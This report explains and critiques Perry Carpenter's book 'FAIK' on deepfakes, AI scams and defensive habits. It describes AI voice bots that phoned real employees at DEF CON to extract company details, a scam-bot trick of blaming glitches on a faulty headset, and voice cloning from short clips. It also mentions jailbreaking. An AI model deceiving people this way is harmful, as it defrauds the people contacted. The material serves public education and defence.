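# Perry Carpenter's "FAIK" (2024): a guide to deepfakes and AI-generated deception

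## The book, its author and its structure

*FAIK*, by Perry Carpenter, is a guide for general readers to deepfakes, disinformation and scams in the age of artificial intelligence. The title respells "fake" to include the letters AI, and the subtitle begins "A Practical Guide to Living in a World of Deepfakes". Carpenter is an American cybersecurity specialist who has spent most of his career on how criminals get into computer systems by fooling the people who use them. Wiley published the book in October 2024 with a 2025 copyright date, so library and bookshop records give different years.

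Carpenter's central claim is that AI has made old cons cheaper to run, more convincing and easier to aim at large numbers of people. He argues that they still work by exploiting ordinary human psychology, so the main defence is practice in noticing manipulation. He wrote for people without technical training. The introduction opens with an exchange in which he asks ChatGPT how to discuss AI without getting too technical, and Wiley describes the book as "accessible to everyone".

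### Terms

Generative AI means AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. Most readers will know ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Synthetic media is what such systems create or alter. Carpenter defines it in a footnote to chapter 1 as "just a fancy way of saying" AI-generated content, and adds that it covers cases in which algorithms "create, change, or mess with data and media". Many fakes start from genuine material. Fowler (2026), in *Perry Carpenter KB4-CON 2026 Q&A*, described a fake video in which an Irish presidential candidate seemed to announce her withdrawal from the race. Whoever made it took old footage of her, added new audio and altered her lips to match.

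That video is a deepfake, which is synthetic media that makes a person appear to say or do something they did not. In his footnote, Carpenter uses the word a little more loosely for AI manipulation of content in general, often done to fool people.

Social engineering is an older idea that doesn't require AI. It means manipulating people into giving up information, money or access. Phishing does this through fraudulent messages, and vishing, or voice phishing, does it through phone calls. The introduction gives two examples that use AI: an email that copies the writing style of the recipient's boss, and an audio clip that sounds like a relative begging for urgent help, which a scammer could play over the phone. Neither trick is new, but until recently the second required a very good mimic.

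### The author

Carpenter was a computer programmer before he moved into security. He told Fowler that about 25 years ago he noticed that companies were spending heavily on security technology while attackers kept getting in through people. He said in the same interview that he has no formal training in psychology, but he has read widely in behavioural science and taken classes in theatrical hypnosis and pickpocketing, both of which he regards as exercises in managing attention. In the book he describes himself as a child who was always offering to show people a magic trick, and he still includes mentalism (stage illusions of mind-reading) in his conference talks. His LinkedIn profile lists him as a "deceptionologist".

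Carpenter held security jobs at Alltel, Fidelity Information Services and Walmart, according to KnowBe4, his present employer, and then became a research director at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. There he led research on security awareness and on getting employees to resist phishing, according to his profile at SANS, a security training organisation. He has a master's degree in information assurance from Norwich University in Vermont. KnowBe4 hired him in March 2017, according to a company post by its chief executive, Sjouwerman's *KnowBe4 Appoints Former Gartner Research Analyst Perry Carpenter as Chief Evangelist* (2017). His title was Chief Human Risk Management Strategist when *FAIK* came out, and by May 2026 it was Chief Deception Strategist.

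*FAIK* is Carpenter's third book for Wiley. Dark Reading's profile *Perry Carpenter* lists the other two as *Transformational Security Awareness* (2019) and *The Security Culture Playbook* (2022), which he wrote with a co-author. Both are for people who run security programmes inside organisations, while *FAIK* addresses a similar concern for the general public. Carpenter dedicated it to Kevin Mitnick, the hacker turned security teacher who had been KnowBe4's Chief Hacking Officer and died in July 2023.

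KnowBe4 sells training against the threats that the book describes. Its main business is security awareness courses and simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff harmless fake scams to see who clicks. In December 2025 KnowBe4 (2025) added a deepfake course, for which a customer can generate a fake video of one of its own executives. Carpenter promoted the course in the press release, saying that "awareness and preparedness remain our strongest defenses", which is close to the conclusion of *FAIK*. He may well hold this view for good reasons, and he held versions of it before he joined the company, but evidence from outside the training industry deserves more weight than the industry's own figures. One such figure, from the 2017 announcement, is that the share of users who are prone to phishing falls from 15–20 percent to 1–2 percent after a year of the company's programme.

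### The foreword

Rachel Tobac, who wrote the foreword, is an ethical hacker who runs SocialProof Security. She is known for showing prominent people how easily a stranger can trick them. They have included the CNN reporter Donie O'Sullivan, the film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sharyn Alfonsi, a correspondent for the television programme *60 Minutes*.

She opens with the moment after she hacked Carpenter, with his consent, on stage in front of more than 1,500 people. She had shown the audience how she collected publicly available information about him, cloned his voice, and built an attack around what she had found. She reports that the audience gasped, and adds that the same techniques work even better on someone who does not expect them.

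The demonstration is good evidence that a skilled person can do this to a public figure. Carpenter hosts podcasts, so recordings of his voice are easy to find. The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often criminals make the same effort to target an ordinary person, and Tobac gives no figures on that. She also asserts that AI fakes are well past the point where most people can tell them from the real thing. Researchers can test this claim, but she does not do so in the foreword. She advises readers to "stay politely paranoid".

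### Two intelligences

In his introduction, dated September 2024, Carpenter worries that the book may be obsolete by the time it reaches a shelf. He writes that he has lived through the arrival of the internet and the smartphone, but has seen nothing spread as fast as AI has since ChatGPT. He therefore bases the book on principles of human and artificial intelligence that he thinks will outlast particular products, including how the two work together and how they clash.

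Carpenter compares human and artificial intelligence in what he calls a tale of two intelligences. He says humans learn, reason and create in ways that machines do not match, grasp context, and are good at making intuitive leaps. He credits AI with processing huge amounts of data quickly, detecting patterns that people miss, and making decisions with "unwavering consistency". He thinks the combination can be transformative, and that the danger comes when bad actors use AI's strengths to exploit human weaknesses.

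This list of constants is less reliable than it sounds. Chatbots were never especially consistent. They can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and chapter 4 of Carpenter's own book is titled "Bias, Data Poisoning, & Output Oddities". His claim about human reasoning described the machines of 2024, and he partly concedes this when he adds that AI had begun to equal or exceed people in certain domains. By the end of 2026, it does so in considerably more. The part about people as targets still holds, because a scam that plays on fear for a relative works the same way whichever program cloned the voice. Most of Carpenter's argument depends only on that part.

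Carpenter calls human intelligence "our greatest asset" against deception, but he also says that deceivers exploit human nature. These claims are compatible if people can learn to notice when they are being fooled, and the book's practical value depends on whether they can.

In the introduction, Carpenter presents AI as a net benefit to humanity and as a tool that takes its moral character from whoever uses it. It helps people get "farther faster", including people with malicious intent. He says society should prevent or reduce misuse, but he writes mostly about what individual readers can learn to do. One objection is that the neutral-tool view leaves out the developer, who decides what an AI system will refuse to produce and which people can use it.

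Carpenter also used AI to help write the book. He borrows a distinction from Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School and the author of *Co-Intelligence*. A "centaur" keeps human and machine work clearly separate, using AI for particular tasks, while a "cyborg" passes work back and forth with it continuously. Carpenter prefers the cyborg mode for creative tasks and says he worked that way on *FAIK*. The AI suggested topics he might have overlooked and simpler versions of sentences he had made too complicated. He does not say in the introduction how much of the final wording came from it.

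### Form and contents

This description of the book is based on the foreword, the introduction and the first seven pages of chapter 1. For the rest of the book, it relies on the table of contents, reviews and Carpenter's statements elsewhere.

Every chapter begins with a short fictional scene under the heading "Whispers from the Static". Carpenter wanted these scenes to read like a thriller or a news exposé, and asks readers to immerse themselves in them. The first is about a faked video of a friend named Sarah crying and asking for donations. An explanation follows each scene, then a list of takeaways in every chapter except chapter 5. Chapters 9 and 10 also have exercises, under the heading "Let's Make It Fun". The opening pages are informal, with jokes in the footnotes.

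The scenes make an abstract danger easy to picture, which is presumably their purpose. But they are invented, so a reader who remembers Sarah's video more vividly than any statistic will know what a scam could look like but not how common it is. Carpenter has since taken the dramatic approach further. In January 2025 he released a ten-part audio series with acted scenes and expert interviews, along with a discussion guide of more than 40 pages, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Educational Toolkit Protects Teachers and Students From AI-Driven Cyber Attacks* (2025). He offered both to universities, book clubs and corporate training programmes.

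The ten chapters fall into three parts. Chapters 1 to 3, which take up 58 pages, introduce deception and AI. Carpenter starts chapter 1 with the Trojan horse and the snake oil salesman, then moves through the printing press and the telegraph to email and social media. Later headings cover why synthetic media gets past people's defences. Chapter 2 has an eleven-page section called "Brief History of AI Advances", followed by one on whether AI is alive and really understands anything. The headings in chapter 3 cover the mindset of hackers and "Deceptionology 101", Carpenter's introduction to the study of how deception works.

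Chapters 4 to 7 cover the threats and, at 98 pages, form the longest part of the book. Chapter 4 has sections on bias and on hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Chapter 5 covers disinformation, with headings on its AI-driven forms and their tactics. Chapter 6, on deepfakes, is the longest chapter. It includes a section on the effectiveness of low-tech deception and fifteen pages headed "How Bad Actors Can Corrupt the Morals of AI Systems". The next heading refers to jailbreaking, which means getting an AI system to ignore its safety rules. Chapter 7 covers present and future scams. It opens with the exploitation zone, Carpenter's name for the widening gap between what technology can do and how fast people adapt, and includes his story of building several scam bots with generative AI. According to Rothke's review for the RSA security conference, *Ben's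 Book of the Month*, the book covers kinds of deception ranging from phishing and financial fraud to romance scams and online harassment.

Chapters 8 to 10, which fill 76 pages, are about protection. In chapter 8, on media literacy, Carpenter recommends SIFT, a four-step routine for checking claims online. According to Mark Rowe's (2025) review *FAIK*, Carpenter also lists ten fact-checking websites and warns that a list of tips for spotting fakes may soon go stale and leave people overconfident. Chapter 9 has fourteen pages on mental defences and eight on technical ones, which suggests that Carpenter is more interested in the mental ones. BetaNews' review *Navigating the world of disinformation, deepfakes and AI-generated deception* notes that the later chapters also cover the limits of technical methods.

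Chapter 10, "A New Hope", widens the advice from individuals to communities. Carpenter writes that criminals have means, motive and opportunity, "but so do we", which the Irish Tech News review calls a powerful call to action. An appendix adds resources and suggests that families agree on a code word and a gesture, so that anyone who gets an urgent call for money from a relative can ask for the agreed sign. According to Rowe, Carpenter ends the book with a couple of pages of comments from an AI system that he had fed the text. The system replied that it lacks the human ability to understand context and feel empathy. This agrees with the introduction but offers limited independent support, because the system had just processed a book that makes the same point.

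## How generative AI changes deception

### Old cons, cheaper labour

In the late 1800s, swindlers wrote to strangers posing as a rich prisoner who would share his fortune with anyone who paid the fees and bribes he needed to get to it. Neither the prisoner nor the fortune existed. Carpenter tells the story of this "Spanish prisoner" con in chapter 1 because most readers have seen a later version of it, the email from a Nigerian prince who needs help with a large sum he cannot reach. Both are advance-fee frauds, in which the victim pays a small sum up front for a larger one that never arrives. Email let swindlers reach more people for less money, but the story barely changed.

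Carpenter sees AI as the next such step, one that adds both scale and polish. A chatbot can write fluent English for someone who can't. Email had already made it almost free to contact a million people, but the work of handling replies still limited the scale of a scam. A swindler had to answer questions, keep the story straight and win the victim's trust, and every new victim took more hours of somebody's time.

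Generative AI can do much of that work. In *AI, Deepfakes, and the Future of Financial Deception*, Carpenter (2025) told the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that one operation can now run thousands of individualised scams at once. He gave no source for the number. His example was "pig butchering", in which a criminal spends a long time befriending someone before suggesting a fake investment. In McKay's *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks*, J.C. Carruthers, president of the security firm Snowfensive, warns that scammers who use AI don't need the staffed call centres that allow investigators to find them and shut them down.

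### The exploitation zone

Carpenter uses his idea of the exploitation zone to explain why criminals do so well out of new technology. In the SEC testimony, he says that technology improves exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor in each period, while people, institutions and regulators adapt slowly and roughly linearly, adding a similar amount each time. He says criminals work in the gap between the two, where their targets don't know what the technology can do and technical safeguards are weak.

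If he is right about the two growth rates, the gap must eventually widen, and by more each year. Suppose technology and adaptation both start at 1, and each year technology doubles while adaptation gains 3. After three years, adaptation leads by 10 to 8. A year later technology leads by 16 to 13, and after ten years by 1,024 to 31. If adaptation gained 30 a year instead, technology would still overtake it in year eight.

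Carpenter credits the idea to Astro Teller of Google X, Google's research lab. Teller drew the graph on a whiteboard for the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who printed it in his 2016 book *Thank You for Being Late* and described the scene at a public talk that December (Brookings Institution transcript, *Thank You for Being Late*, 2016). The line for human adaptation rises gently, while the line for technology stays low for centuries and then shoots up past it. Teller marked a spot where technology was already ahead and wrote "We are here", then added a dotted line to show how faster learning and smarter government might raise the rate of adaptation. Carpenter added criminals to the picture, placing them in the gap between technology and human adaptation.

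Friedman fairly called the drawing an "abstraction", since neither line has a unit. Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* criticized the graph at the time for not defining technology, its rate of change, or human adaptability. The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate from the same part of Friedman's book, recorded in a reader's notes, service-science.info's *Book*. By that estimate, society takes ten to fifteen years to understand a new technology and write rules for it, while the technology may come and go in five to seven. This is a rough guess about regulation and doesn't measure how quickly a person learns to distrust a phone call.

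Gizmodo also doubted that change was speeding up, citing the spread of television from 8 percent of Americans in 1950 to 59 percent of households four years later. But that comparison predates ChatGPT, and it measures how fast people bought a technology, while Carpenter is concerned with what technology can do.

His premise about adaptation has a different weakness. Adaptation often comes in jumps, and criminals respond by moving to channels that are less well defended. In *Scam (increasingly) likely*, an article for IBM, Kosinski reports that better spam filters have made fraudulent email much less productive, which is one reason attackers have turned to the telephone, where filters work less well. This looks more like several separate gaps, some of which close, than one widening gap. Carpenter supports the idea of a single gap with alarming examples, but examples of successful fraud can't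 show whether defences in general are falling behind.

Taken literally, the model would also undermine Carpenter's own book, because steady training can't keep up with an exponential curve. He ends the testimony with a more modest claim, that the zone will always exist but the harm depends on how well people recognise and manage it. This claim doesn't depend on the curves, since a family code word is as useful against an excellent voice clone as against a poor one.

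### Money and minds

Carpenter told the SEC that nearly all deception is meant either to get money through fraud or to win minds through campaigns that influence what people believe.

Carpenter illustrates deception for money with a real case from early 2024. A finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what appeared to be company executives, all of them synthetic, and wired $25 million to the criminals. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* identifies the firm as Arup.

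Such cases are not typical. Jessica Barker, a security consultant interviewed in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026), said that attackers mostly clone voices, which can take only a few seconds of audio, and keep video for specific, valuable targets.

As an example of deception that targets minds, Carpenter asked the committee to imagine a fake statement in which the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announces an emergency rise in interest rates, and markets react before anyone can check it. He also cites press coverage of a real case from May 2023, when a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. His other examples are bots that simulate public agreement and the liar's dividend, which is the advantage a liar gains when people can dismiss real evidence as fake.

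The division sorts deceptions by purpose, but some have two purposes. Whoever faked the Federal Reserve statement, for example, might have bet on the market beforehand. Harassment, which Rothke's review lists among the book's subjects, fits neither category well. The two kinds also differ in how easy their damage is to measure. A company knows when it has lost $25 million, but a change in public opinion has many possible causes. Carpenter gives a good example of this difficulty in chapter 1, where he recounts the panic that Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* supposedly caused in 1938, then explains that a newspaper largely invented the mass panic.

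### Three capabilities

In the same testimony, Carpenter named three technical developments that he thinks have transformed deception. One, which he calls multimodal synthesis, is AI's ability to produce text, voice and video that support each other. A victim who doubts an email can get a phone call that seems to confirm it. Combining channels appears to help attackers, with or without synthetic media. Page cites a 2026 Verizon report in which fake text messages followed by voice calls succeeded 40 percent more often than ordinary email phishing.

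Carpenter also discusses how people assemble AI systems from parts. A language model that writes investment advice has no information about where its text goes, so it may be supplying a voice program that makes fraudulent calls. Each part can look harmless to the company that provides it. Carpenter concludes that no single component is responsible for the harm. That is true, but somebody assembled the components, and each provider decides how closely to monitor its customers. Developers also train systems to refuse harmful requests, and the headings of chapter 6 show that Carpenter counts bypassing those safeguards and "uncensored" systems among the dangers.

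The last is personalisation at scale. AI can search public information about many people and write something different for each of them. Automation would let a criminal repeat the kind of research behind Tobac's stage attack with little effort. Carpenter also says such systems can "hijack thoughts". This is a much stronger claim than saying they can write well-targeted emails, and he cites no evidence for it.

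### The DEF CON contest

Carpenter has tested part of this himself. DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosts a contest in which competitors telephone real companies from a soundproof booth while an audience listens. They score points for getting unsuspecting employees to reveal details such as which antivirus software their company uses. In August 2024 the organisers added a match between people and machines, named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Carpenter and Lisa Flynn, a human systems engineer, entered a set of AI voice bots. They competed against J.C. Carruthers and his wife Stephanie, professional social engineers who also run the contest.

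Each side had 22 minutes. According to Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, the bots achieved 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450. The humans used a strong cover story to go after valuable objectives early, so they averaged 125 points per objective to the bots' 85. The commercial tools behind the bots were free or cost up to $20 a month each.

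Carpenter put "PROVED" in his headline, and the following March he told the SEC he had proved that such bots are "just as effective (if not more effective)" as experienced social engineers. In between, he called the result "pretty much even" on his podcast, in *Let's talk Social Engineering* (Carpenter, 2024), which fits the score better. The margin was smaller than the average value of one objective, so one unanswered call could have changed the winner. The match proves that cheap bots can get information out of real employees, but one pair of 22-minute sessions can't establish that they generally equal skilled humans.

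He also says that nobody suspected the caller was a machine. The people who were called behaved as if they were talking to a human, but McKay reports that the organisers don't contact employees afterwards, so nobody asked them whether they had suspected anything. Carpenter calls this a Turing test, but in that test the judge knows that one of the speakers may be a machine. On the other hand, the rules forbid frightening people or asking for passwords. Criminals do both, so the contest may understate what a similar bot could do for them.

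Stephanie Carruthers, who was on the opposing team, supports the less dramatic parts of Carpenter's account. She told Kosinski that she went in "really cocky", expecting the bot to fumble or ask strange questions, but thought it did a "fantastic" job. It used different voices and tactics for different calls, and it persuaded people to visit websites. She expects AI to overtake human callers eventually. She sells social engineering tests and had a contest to promote, but she had no obvious reason to flatter the other team.

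A year later the organisers held a contest for bots alone, with five teams and Carpenter among the judges. *Hacking the Human Voice*, a report by the winning team, DirectDefense, says their bot got someone to open a web address and read back an error code. In *Vishing*, Wintermeyer reports that the contest's bots often replied seconds late, one was insulting, and others kept repeating the same question, though he still saw enormous potential. The contest had no human team, so it couldn't settle the question from 2024.

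Wintermeyer reports that judges in the 2025 contest for humans asked callers to pretend to be bots and to say at the start that the call was automated. Many employees cooperated anyway. If people will answer questions from a caller who claims to be a machine, a convincing human voice is less essential than Carpenter's account implies.

Human callers also succeed so often that AI has little room to improve on their success rate. Wintermeyer estimates that about 70 percent of the calls in the contest produced something useful, and Stephanie Carruthers says her team has succeeded every time a client has asked it to talk a help desk into resetting a password. A bot's advantage is that it can make far more calls. *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34*, the security firm CovertSwarm's impressions of the 2026 conference, still describes urgency and "a human touch" as more effective than elaborate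 scripts.

### How common deepfake fraud is

Carpenter opened his SEC testimony with two survey figures, both weaker than they sound. One was that 25.9 percent of executives report one or more deepfake incidents at their organisations. It comes from a poll the consulting firm Deloitte took of its webcast audience in May 2024, with 2,190 votes on the question. Deloitte's *Generative AI and the fight for trust* (2024) shows that the question covered only incidents aimed at financial and accounting data, and that 36.8 percent answered "don't know" or "not applicable". Without them, the share who said yes would be about 41 percent. Deloitte did not check the answers, and people who watch a webcast about AI and trust may not resemble executives in general.

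Carpenter's other figure is that 92 percent of companies have lost money to a deepfake. He took it from a trade magazine, but it originated in a survey of 575 business decision-makers in five countries, which Sapio Research conducted for Regula, a company that sells identity verification. Regula's *Deepfake Fraud Costs the Financial Sector an Average of $600,000* (2024) words the finding oddly, as "losses of up to $450,000" for 92 percent of businesses. *The Impact of Deepfake Fraud* (Patishman, 2024), a Regula executive's article on the same survey, instead gives 92 percent as the share that had experienced identity fraud of any kind.

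Patishman also reports that about half of companies have encountered audio deepfakes and about half have encountered video deepfakes. For 92 percent to have lost money to one or the other, hardly any company could have encountered both. The 92 percent figure may have been attached to the wrong question before publication, and it is too doubtful to rely on.

Newer surveys suggest that attempts are common but serious damage is much rarer. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) reports that 62 percent of organisations had faced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months that used social engineering or exploited automated processes. Çelebi (2025) describes a survey with the same 62 percent figure, in which 44 percent of businesses had received at least one deepfake audio call. Only 6 percent of those incidents led to disruption, financial loss or loss of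 intellectual property.

In November 2026, Page reported a newer Gartner finding that 41 percent of chief information security officers had seen at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake in the past year. This is lower than 62 percent, but it leaves out attacks on automated processes, so it doesn't show that the problem is shrinking. All these surveys are based on managers' answers about their organisations, so general readers of *FAIK* can't use them to judge how likely they are to get a fake call from a relative.

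## Human psychology as the target, and the habits meant to protect it

### Trust, greed and fear

In his SEC testimony, Carpenter said that "people—not systems—are the targets" of AI-driven fraud. His colleagues Sawyer and Canham (2025) made the same point on a slide at the Black Hat security conference, which read "The Attack Surface is Between your Ears". In computer security, an attack surface is every point where an intruder might get in. In chapter 1 of *FAIK*, Carpenter writes that scammers "exploit trust, leverage greed, and weaponize fear".

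Carpenter thinks these reactions are as old as human nature, and he uses ancient examples to show it. The Trojans welcomed the wooden horse because they wanted to believe in it. The Oracle of Delphi made prophecies vague enough to fit any outcome, and he says she prospered by giving people the answers they wanted. Examples of successful cons can't show how often people see through deception, but his argument depends only on the claim that frightened or hopeful people check less.

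If the reactions are old, better fakes matter because they trigger those reactions more reliably. A letter about a relative in jail leaves the reader to imagine the relative's voice, while a phone call with a cloned voice lets the victim hear it. But in *Attack of the Deepfakes. New AI Risks for Business*, a Cyber Crime Junkies podcast interview he gave after the book came out, Carpenter says deepfakes "don't have to be all that good" if the story around them raises enough emotion. Someone who hears that a relative has been in an accident expects the relative's voice to sound strange. When Carpenter builds a scam bot, he has it complain at the start about a faulty headset or a slow computer, so that the listener has an innocent explanation for every glitch and pause.

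So a fake has to be good enough, but beyond that point its success depends mostly on the story. The warning in the book's introduction that our senses "can no longer be trusted" therefore seems to slightly overstate the importance of the technology.

### Deceptionology

Carpenter was already using the word "deceptionology" in *Deceptionology 101*, a 2021 episode of his podcast *8th Layer Insights*, where he said that people are "very, very easily deceived". He assembles deceptionology from psychology, military theory and stage magic, and it isn't an academic discipline.

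Security Boulevard's March 2025 article *Intro to Deceptionology* explains two of the borrowed models. One, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and people rely on it most when they are hurried or overloaded. System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. A scammer uses urgency, fear, curiosity or greed to get a System 1 response before the target slows down enough to have doubts.

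Kahneman made the two systems famous, but he wasn't the first to describe them, contrary to what the article says. He took the labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and he called the systems useful fictions. Critics such as David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue that mental processes don't divide neatly into two groups, since a process can be fast and still intentional. Intuition can also protect people, as when an experienced bookkeeper feels that an invoice is wrong before she can say why. The practical advice still holds, because people in a hurry are less likely to check, whether or not the mind has two systems.

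The other model is the OODA loop, which stands for observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, devised it to explain how people make decisions in conflict. Security Boulevard takes a fake bank message through it:

1. Observe: you see an urgent message from your bank.
2. Orient: you understand that the bank is trying to protect your account.
3. Decide: you choose to click the link.
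4. Act: you enter your login details on a fake website.

Deciding to click is reasonable if the bank really sent the message. In a scam, the reader goes wrong at the second step, by believing that it did. Someone who stops there and opens the bank's app instead avoids the scam, even without noticing anything wrong with the message.

Soldiers usually learn Boyd's OODA loop as a lesson in speed. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, describe military advantage as going through the steps more skilfully and rapidly than an opponent. An article in Small Wars Journal objects that the best decision depends on what the opponent is doing, so Boyd wasn't simply recommending faster decisions. This second reading is more useful against fraud, because the scammer usually invented the deadline and the target therefore loses little by ignoring it.

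### Sarah's video

Carpenter's first chapter opens with a scene that is a good test of the theory. You are on the couch after an exhausting day, scrolling through Facebook, when you see a video of your best friend, Sarah, sobbing. She says her mother died last night and the family has set up a GoFundMe for the funeral costs. You are about to call her, but you think of how many people must want her attention and send a short text of condolence instead. An hour later she phones, baffled, because she has just had dinner with her mother. The video was a fake that copied her face, her voice and even her bedroom.

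The following interpretation is not Carpenter's. Emotion replaces checking when "you" put the phone call aside. Until then, "you" have the right impulse, which is to call, though the purpose is to comfort and not to verify. The call is put aside out of tact, not greed or fear in the usual sense. The more convincing Sarah's grief is, the ruder it seems to disturb her, so the fake discourages the one act that would expose it.

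The decision also looks a good deal like System 2 thinking, because "you" pause, reconsider and choose the more thoughtful option. But "you" think only about how to treat a bereaved friend. Slowing down helps only if the person uses the time to ask the right question, which here is whether the friend is bereaved.

A call would have exposed the fake in seconds, because Sarah would have answered and her mother was alive. The text also exposed it, but only because it went to Sarah's real number and happened to puzzle her enough to call back. By then the fundraiser had been open for at least another hour. A better text would have asked, "Is this really your fundraiser?" If the fake had been a phone call in Sarah's voice, the equivalent check would have been to hang up and dial the number already saved in the phone.

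### Looking harder doesn't help much

Watching more closely probably would not have helped "you" spot the fake. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers on how well people tell fake material from real. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, covers 86,155 participants and puts average accuracy at 55.54 percent, where guessing would score about 50. The margin of error runs from 48.87 to 62.10 percent, so people may have done no better than guessing. They averaged 57 percent on video, 53 percent on images and 52 percent on text. Accuracy was highest for audio, at 62 percent, but that figure is based on only eight results, which varied widely.

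A newer review reached almost the same figure. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still photographs and found 56.1 percent accuracy, which in their analysis was better than chance. Even if that small edge over guessing is real, it is too small to rely on when money is at stake. These results support Tobac's claim in the foreword that most people can no longer tell real from fake.

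Training and other aids raise the scores somewhat. In experiments that tried to improve detection, Stockner and colleagues found 62.2 percent accuracy, and Diel and colleagues found 65.14 percent with methods such as feedback training and AI support, so more than a third of the judgements were still wrong. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed such attempts in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found mixed results. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of synthetic speech, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped.

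More encouragingly, *Is this real?*, published in January 2026, found that people judged deepfake videos rather well and beat the software they were compared with. Those who thought more analytically and had better internet skills did best. This fits Carpenter's faith in deliberate thinking, but it is a correlation and doesn't show that teaching people to think analytically would make them better at judging deepfakes.

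In all these experiments, participants know they are judging whether something is fake. The target of a real scam has no such warning, but she can phone somebody instead of relying only on what she sees on the screen.

Carpenter told Cyber Crime Junkies that people looking at a picture should ask why they are seeing it, what story it tells, what emotion it is meant to raise, and what it is meant to make them do or believe, instead of counting the fingers in it. These questions also help with a real but misleadingly cropped photograph, which a deepfake detector would pass because nothing in it is synthetic.

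### The habits

Security Boulevard recommends five habits that follow from the theory. The first is mindfulness, which it describes as being quick to evaluate but slow to act. The second is SIFT, which digital literacy specialist Mike Caulfield devised for students. Carpenter also recommends SIFT in his testimony, but cites a University of Chicago library guide instead of Caulfield. Readers can try its four steps on Sarah's video.

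**Stop** means pausing before donating, sharing or replying, and noticing how strong the feeling is. **Investigate the source** means checking whose account posted the video and who will receive the money. **Find trusted coverage** means looking for reports from people with a record of getting things right. No newspaper will have covered the death of Sarah's mother, so the nearest equivalent is asking a relative or a mutual friend. **Trace to the original** means following a claim, quotation or clip back to where it came from, which here is Sarah. SIFT suits public claims better than private ones, but in this case it still leads to the right check, which is phoning her.

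The remaining habits are knowing your own emotional triggers, looking for opposing views and verifying things before sharing them. People who know they are anxious or impatient, for example, might decide in advance to distrust any message that demands an answer within the hour. Checking before sharing protects other people, who tend to trust what a friend passes on. Looking for opposing views is more relevant to Carpenter's other category, deception aimed at minds, and to the problem he describes in chapter 1, that social media feeds mostly show people what they already believe. It does little to help someone on the phone with a scammer posing as their bank.

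Carpenter also suggests making a deepfake yourself, which is more fun. He argues that choosing a picture to tell the story and an emotion to move the viewer teaches people to recognise those choices in someone else's fake. He also wants schools to teach the subject over generations, as societies once taught people to wear seat belts, and cites Estonia and Taiwan as places that already do. He offers no measurements of how well either approach works.

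People told to "slow down" must remember that advice when fear makes remembering hardest. A rule agreed in advance is easier to follow. Besides a family code word, Carpenter suggests asking for the secret ingredient in grandma's chili, and perhaps having the caller put a finger on their nose if it's a video call. He admits this can look stupid. Families who haven't chosen a code word can still ask about a shared memory. A later episode, Cyber Crime Junkies' *Deepfake Attacks, Voice Cloning, and Why AI Social Engineering Works*, mentions an attack that failed because the target asked the caller which book he had recently recommended.

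### Can people learn this in an hour?

In his testimony, Carpenter cited a study in which older adults correctly judged whether news was true or fake 64 percent of the time before a one-hour course and 85 percent afterward. He gave the numbers correctly but attributed the study to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* when it had appeared in *Scientific Reports*. He also presented it as an example of media literacy helping investors question suspicious content, although the researchers tested news headlines and nobody had money at stake.

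Moore and Hancock (2022), in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, studied 143 people, with an average age of 67, who took an online course called MediaWise for Seniors during the 2020 US election. The course taught them to check what other sources say about a claim by opening new browser tabs, and to search for earlier uses of a picture. Participants rated six headlines before the course and six new ones after it, with three true and three false each time. Accuracy in a comparison group of 238 people who did not take the course went from 55 to 57 percent.

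The course mostly taught people to believe true headlines. Their accuracy on those rose from 52 to 88 percent, while their accuracy on false ones rose only from 75 to 82 percent. The share of headlines that participants said they had looked up before answering went from 4 to 71 percent, so the improvement most likely came from checking. This is encouraging for Carpenter's advice, which depends on people checking rather than on having a sharp eye.

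The study has limits. Participants chose whether to take the course, so the two groups were not random. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the course-takers with 80 people in the other group who said they would have been willing to enrol, and got similar results. They tested people immediately after the course, so nobody knows whether the habit lasted a month. Judging a list of headlines during a calm hour is also very different from answering a phone call in an imitation of a grandchild's voice.

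### Suspicion and the liar's dividend

A book that trains the public to be suspicious might increase the liar's dividend, because a politician caught on a genuine recording could more easily call it a fake. In May 2026 Carpenter told Fowler that he expects society to end up with "a default disbelief" in whatever it sees. He thinks people will apply it selectively, accepting fakes that suit them and dismissing real videos that don't, so only deceivers will gain.

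Some of the advice leans this way. Security Boulevard tells readers to develop a sceptical nature, and the Sarah scene ends with the thought that "you" can't safely take anything at face value. Moore and Hancock cite research estimating that about 99 percent of the news people encounter has not been shown to be false. At that rate, a person who disbelieves everything will be wrong far more often than one who believes everything. They also describe an earlier course, tested in the United States and India, that made people better at rejecting false news but more likely to reject true news too.

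But checking and disbelieving are different habits. SIFT involves finding coverage you can trust, which is impossible if you trust nothing, and training can raise belief in true stories, as it did in the course for older adults. The lesson of Sarah's video could simply be to call before sending money, which is much narrower than the lesson in the scene. This reply works best for fraud. A voter can't phone a politician to ask whether a recording is genuine, and has to rely on journalists and others who can examine it. A checking routine also won't help much if people use it only on claims they already dislike.

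### When the target is an AI tool

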